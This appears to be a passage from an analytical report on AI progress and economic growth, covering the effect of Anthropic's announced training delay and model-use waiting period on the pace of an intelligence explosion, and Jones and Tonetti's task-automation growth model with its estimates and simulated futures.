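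Neither calculation sets a minimum length for a round, so software can still go to infinity in the spreadsheet. Ord's theorem would rule that out if there were a minimum, though the early months might look much the same. Forethought also leaves out improvements that need no retraining, such as better fine-tuning and more efficient ways of running a model, and suggests that these could make a very fast explosion possible. Ord expects less from loops that leave the underlying model unchanged. Nobody has yet measured how far a fixed model can improve this way.

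### The delays at Anthropic

A company can also lengthen a round on purpose. Amodei announced two such delays at Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026). The company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on the capabilities of later models.

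The AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this figure is slightly too low.

The loss is small because researchers keep looking for better methods with their existing models while pretraining waits. If the new model would let them work 10% faster, a six-week delay loses the company about four days, since six weeks of work with the old model would take about 38 days with the new one. The company recovers some of that loss because the January run can use what researchers discovered in the meantime, and should therefore produce a better model than the November run would have. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) argues against blocking training because better algorithms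 would accumulate during the delay.

The chips don't have to sit idle either. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model, most of the freed capacity went to other models. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished a pretraining run and would use the time for later stages of training, though the announcement doesn't confirm this or rule it out.

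The loss would be much larger if the new model sped up research more. If it doubled the pace, six weeks without it would delay the work by three weeks.

### Waiting before using a new model

The 14-day wait affects every round rather than one, so its cost adds up. Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for all frontier companies. How much such a wait slows progress depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose the pace of improvement is proportional to the capability of the best model that researchers may use, and capability would double every D₀ days without a wait. During a wait of W days, the newest model gets ahead of the usable one by a factor of 2^(W/D), where D is the new doubling time. Progress slows by that factor, so

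D = D₀ · 2^(W/D).

| Doubling time without a wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 360 days | 370 days | 400 days |
| 180 days | 189 days | 218 days |
| 30 days | 39 days | 60 days |
| 7 days | 14 days | 29 days |

A fixed wait hardly matters while AI improves slowly, because each new model is only a little better than the last, but it could take up most of the time in a fast intelligence explosion.

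The AI Futures Project's more detailed model shows a similar pattern. According to Lifland, a 14-day wait throughout the takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months, though Lifland stresses that these estimates are very uncertain. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, but they use the same project's model, so their agreement with Lifland is not independent confirmation.

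Critics consider a 14-day wait far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes for the sake of argument that a runaway loop would need six more generations of Claude. Even if all research stopped during each wait, six waits would add up to only 12 weeks.

Slowing every step of the loop has a much larger effect than delaying one. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) roughly estimates that limiting capabilities research to 15% of companies' compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Researchers could not use the time to run their usual experiments with an older model, because they would lack the chips.

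## From faster research to national output

Faster research raises national output only when companies put its results to use, and some kinds of research will speed up much more than others. Benjamin Jones describes this as a double bottleneck, in which slow steps hold back each field of research and the slow fields then hold back productivity across the economy.

### When one part of the economy pulls ahead

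Suppose half of a country's spending goes on goods that improve through computational research and half on goods that improve through physical experiments. Productivity in both halves grows by 1% a year. AI then makes the computational research ten times as fast, so productivity growth in the first half rises to 10% a year, while growth in the second half stays at 1%. Total growth rises from 1% to 5.5%.

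The jump does not last. Goods in the first half keep getting cheaper, and if σ between the two kinds of goods is 1/2, the share of spending that goes to them falls to 29% after 20 years and about 10% after 50. Total growth falls to 3.6% and then 1.9% at those dates, and continues toward 1%, even though computational research is still ten times as fast as before.

Computers seem to have followed this pattern. Jones and Tonetti report that a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet the share of US business income that pays for the use of computers rose only from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late-1990s boom, and has since fallen to 3.0%. Companies use far more computing than in 2000 but spend a smaller share of their income on it, as expected when σ is below 1.

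The formula for a laboratory that cannot move its money also limits what a country could gain if some tasks became free. If s is the share of national income that pays for those tasks, output rises by a factor of

(1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ)).

Software accounts for about 2% of the US economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by 2% at σ = 1/2 and by less than 1% at σ = 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also consider all cognitive labor, which they take to be a third of the economy. Making it infinitely productive would raise output by about 19% at σ = 0.3, 50% at σ = 1/2 and 238% at σ = 3/4.

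Charles Jones's article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* also gives 19%, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), but with cognitive labor making up half of all inputs. The formula gives that result at σ = 0.2, so the two figures agree only because a lower σ offsets the larger share.

Both figures assume that everyone who did cognitive work stays idle after being replaced. If those workers moved to the remaining tasks and were as useful there as the people and machines already doing them, the 19% gain would become 78%. The 78% figure is an upper limit because an accountant cannot replace a surgeon or a crane, but the true gain over a decade or two is probably well above 19%.

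### One automation process for goods and ideas

These calculations hold the group of automated tasks fixed. Jones and Tonetti's full model, in the version of March 2026, lets machines take over more tasks as technology improves. It works as a loop:

1. The economy spends a fixed share of its output on research.
2. Research adds to the stock of ideas, which makes machines much better at their tasks and people slightly better at theirs.
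3. Companies hand a task to machines once machines can do it more cheaply than people.
4. Output grows, and with it the amount spent on research.

In the model, research uses the same mix of people and machines as the rest of the economy, so a machine that takes over a task in factories and offices takes it over in laboratories at the same time. This keeps the model simple, but it rules out the case that worries many AI researchers, in which AI automates its own development years before it automates nursing or construction. Davidson and colleagues instead give software and chip research their own automation shares, which is one reason they find that growth can explode much sooner.

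Jones and Tonetti take a λ of 1 and a φ of −2 from earlier research for their idea production function. With those values, a lasting 1% increase in research spending eventually raises the stock of ideas by a third of a percent.

Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. Studies of how easily companies replace labor with capital mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7, but these values also reflect companies' decisions to automate more tasks when wages rise. That makes capital and labor look like better substitutes than the tasks themselves are, so they chose a value at the low end. A later draft uses 0.2.

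No statistical office records when machines took over each task, so Jones and Tonetti used estimates from ChatGPT. ChatGPT listed 100 to 150 essential tasks for each industry, all of which people could in principle do, and then estimated how far machines had taken over each one in different years. By this measure, machines did 33% of the tasks in US private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. On average, machines took over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

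This is the weakest part of the evidence, and Jones and Tonetti's January draft described it as the key weak link in their results. Nobody has checked the estimates against historical records. The published ChatGPT instructions for the car industry also include a request to consider how many farms had automated each task, apparently left over from the instructions for agriculture.

### Freezing automation in 1950

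With these estimates, Jones and Tonetti divide up the growth of total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labor and capital combined. They write it as

productivity growth = baseline + (capital's share of income) × (how much faster machines improve than people).

The baseline covers people's improvement at their tasks and everything else that raises productivity, such as better products. In US private business, productivity grew by 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023. The baseline was at most −0.1% a year, capital's share averaged 35%, and machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Almost all the growth therefore came from the second term, which is capital's share multiplied by the difference between how fast machines and people improved.

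Automating a task brings no immediate gain, because companies switch when a machine costs the same as a person doing the task. The gain comes later, as the machine improves in a way the person would not have.

Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if machines had improved just as fast but had never taken over another task after 1950. Machines would have done the third of tasks they already performed at extremely low cost. Capital's share of income would have fallen from 35% almost to zero, instead of rising to 42%, and further improvements in machines would have added almost nothing. At least 87% of productivity growth since 1950 would not have occurred.

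The loss is smaller in single industries. Freezing automation in 1987 would have removed at least 57% of later productivity growth in car manufacturing, 50% in retail and in software, and 20% in computers. Less time had passed since this freeze, and the baseline in the computer industry was very high.

The result for private business depends heavily on σ and on ChatGPT's estimates:

| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, half the automation rate |
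|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people, at least (percentage points a year) | 2.2 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| Productivity growth lost by freezing automation in 1950, at least | 57% | 87% | 134% | Not reported |

A loss of 134% means productivity would have fallen for 73 years. That is hard to believe, so at σ = 0.5 ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate is probably too high. If the true rate were half as high, machines' lead over people would nearly vanish, and the guaranteed loss from the freeze would be only a few percent of growth. The economists can show that spreading automation to new tasks drove most of American productivity growth only if ChatGPT's dates are roughly right.

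### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti run the model forward from 2020 in two ways. In the first, AI continues past patterns, and machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, people are 13% richer than they would be with constant growth.

In the second scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. These dates are illustrative, because in the simulation the whole economy grows at more than twice its usual rate from 2020, which did not happen. If that faster growth began today, every date would be several years later.

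The projections have changed between versions. If past patterns continue, the projected income gain by 2060 was 19% in January, 13% in March and 15% in Charles Jones's slides from May. In the faster scenario, projected growth in 2040 rose from 9.6% in March to 13% in May.

Whether growth eventually explodes depends on a quantity that Jones and Tonetti call Φ. If output rises by 1%, the extra research it pays for eventually raises output by another Φ percent. As in Davidson and colleagues' condition, growth explodes if this number is above 1. Φ is roughly

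Φ = (rate at which people improve + x/(1 − σ)) / (initial growth rate of output),

where x is the automation rate, the fraction of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. With people improving by 0.5% a year and output growing by 3%, the formula gives these values:

| σ | x = 0.85% (half the past rate) | x = 1.7% (private business) | x = 4% (computers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
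| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 2.8 |

Growth explodes for every σ in the table if automation proceeds at the computer industry's rate, and for none if it proceeds at half the past rate. The past rate is so close to the threshold that small changes determine whether growth explodes. A more exact calculation in the March version puts Φ at 0.95 for private business, just too low for an explosion, while the January version put it above 1. At 0.95, growth would still climb towards 19% a year, though very slowly, so the economy in this model would be out of the ordinary even without an explosion.

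Weak links also slow a growth explosion when one does happen. With Φ at about 2 and growth starting at 4.2%, a simple equation without weak links would reach infinity in 23 years, while the simulation, which includes them, takes almost 40.

### The last 3% of tasks

Jones and Tonetti simulate three long-run outcomes of automation. Machines may eventually do every task, people may keep 3% of tasks forever, or their share may shrink towards zero without reaching it. All three fit the historical data equally well.

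If past patterns hold, the three cases also look the same for the next 75 years, then diverge. If machines do everything, growth explodes. If people keep 3% of tasks, growth rises for a while and then sinks to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people get better at those tasks. In the intermediate case, growth climbs towards 19%.

In the faster scenario, the last 3% matters within a few decades, because machines reach those tasks so much sooner. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people may keep for at least several decades: caring for a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sports. Some of these may not hold back the economy. Most people would still want human athletes, for example, but factories and laboratories would not need them. An economy could leave such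 tasks to people and still grow very fast by most measures if people spent only a small share of their income on them. At a σ of 0.3, that share would not stay small, because the price of human work would rise faster than people cut back on it.

### Whether the past is a guide to AI

US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Over that time the country adopted electricity, the combustion engine, antibiotics, computers and the internet. Several of these also automated parts of research. Yet, as Charles Jones points out, none of them seems to have changed the long-run growth rate. They may, however, have kept it from falling.

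This is good evidence that a single powerful technology does not have to speed up growth. But like the history of research instruments, it concerns machines that each took over a narrow range of tasks. In the model, AI differs from those machines only if it raises the automation rate, so the question is how high that rate could go.

In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. Nearly all of the difference comes from when robots are expected to match people at general work. The blogger expects this in about 2030, while the economists' slower simulation implies the 2040s or later. The blogger thinks Jones and Tonetti's model would produce 30% growth if it included earlier automation.

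That is correct, but the automation would have to be extremely fast. When capital's share of income is stable, income per person in the model grows at roughly the rate at which people improve plus x/(1 − σ). For income per person to grow 30% a year at σ = 0.3, machines would have to take over about 21% of the remaining human tasks every year, 12 times the past rate, which would halve the human share of tasks about every three years. The share of Anthropic's research and development that needs close human supervision has fallen faster than that, but nothing comparable has happened in construction or nursing.

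Adoption has often been slow even after a technology worked. Charles Jones cites self-driving cars, which completed a desert race run by the US defense research agency DARPA in 2005 but still drive only a small share of miles more than 20 years later. Engineers spent much of that time on rare situations, which are themselves weak links. A general robot would face the same problem in thousands of occupations, although what it learned in one could help in others.

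In private business as a whole, the automation rate has been fairly steady since 1950 and has slowed slightly since 2000. In the software industry it has risen substantially, which hints at a change. But the data for single industries end in 2017, or 2021 for agriculture, before language models could do much work, so they cannot show whether the rise in software will spread. The past century of automation is therefore a reasonable guide to how strongly the remaining tasks hold back output, but a poor guide to how quickly AI will automate them, which matters more in this model.

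### How much growth comes from R&D

Jones and Tonetti's accounting does not show how much of past growth came from organized research. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* estimates that such research accounts for only about 20% of growth in US labor productivity, or output per hour, since 1988.

According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, labor productivity grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022, and total factor productivity by 0.8%. The Bureau credits R&D paid for by private companies with 0.2 percentage points. Epoch AI adds another 0.2 for public R&D, based on Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens's finding that it accounts for about a quarter of total factor productivity growth. Together, private and public R&D account for 0.4 of the 1.9 points of labor productivity growth, or 21%. About half of the 1.9 points came from giving each worker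 more equipment and buildings. Better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge explain much of the rest.

On these figures, even a large acceleration of research has a modest effect on growth at first. If AI made all R&D 2.25 times as fast, which is the ceiling in Benjamin Jones's standard example, labor productivity growth would rise from 1.9% to 2.4% a year. A tenfold acceleration would raise it to 5.5%. Epoch AI agrees that fully automating R&D alone would probably add at least a few percentage points to growth.

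But a country could gain more by using the same AI throughout the economy. US companies and households spend about 20 times as much on all labor as on R&D labor. Epoch AI estimates that a 1% increase in all labor raises output by about 0.6%, roughly five times as much as a 1% increase in R&D. Even if R&D caused all growth in total factor productivity, which Epoch AI considers unsupported, its effect on output would be half that of labor.

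The 20% figure probably understates the role of research. Companies buy more equipment partly because research has made it better and made the economy richer. If each point of total factor productivity growth eventually brings enough investment to raise output by 1/0.6 points, as in the models discussed earlier, R&D's 0.4 points become 0.67, or about 35% of labor productivity growth. If R&D caused all growth in total factor productivity, its share would be 70%. Some of the knowledge that spread between companies also began as research. Epoch AI acknowledges that the data may miss benefits to other companies, but doubts these benefits are large enough to make R&D the main source of growth.

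Epoch AI's second argument is that research requires so many different abilities that AI able to do all of it could already do most other jobs. Epoch AI looked at 14 tasks that a US occupational survey lists for medical scientists and judged that abstract reasoning alone is enough for six of them, and for only one of the five most important. The tasks that require more than reasoning include handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing studies. On this view, AI will replace many ordinary jobs before it transforms science.

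Critics have replied that AI research could still be automated early. It needs little physical work, few regulations restrict it, and researchers can try many ideas and keep the few that succeed. AI researchers are also so highly paid that companies would use expensive AI workers to replace them first, and AI companies have records of their own work to train on. The share of research and development that AI already does at Anthropic supports this reply. The reply weakens the argument about timing for AI research, but not for medicine or most other sciences.

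The critics also point out that Epoch AI considers a feedback loop through better software but not one through better chip designs. The chip loop might continue after software research runs short of computing power. Hardware research has by far the strongest feedback in Davidson and colleagues' model, so the omission is serious if historical returns to hardware research continue. A chip loop would still depend on factories and suppliers, and therefore on some of the broad automation that Epoch AI has in mind.

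Another reply is that output is the wrong measure. A government may care more about a lead in weapons, cyberattacks or chip design than about consumer goods, and could use AI in those fields first even if automating shops and offices would add more to national income. Similarly, if medical research gave people several extra decades of healthy life, most would value them greatly, but national output would include mainly the cost of the treatment and what people produced in any extra years of work.
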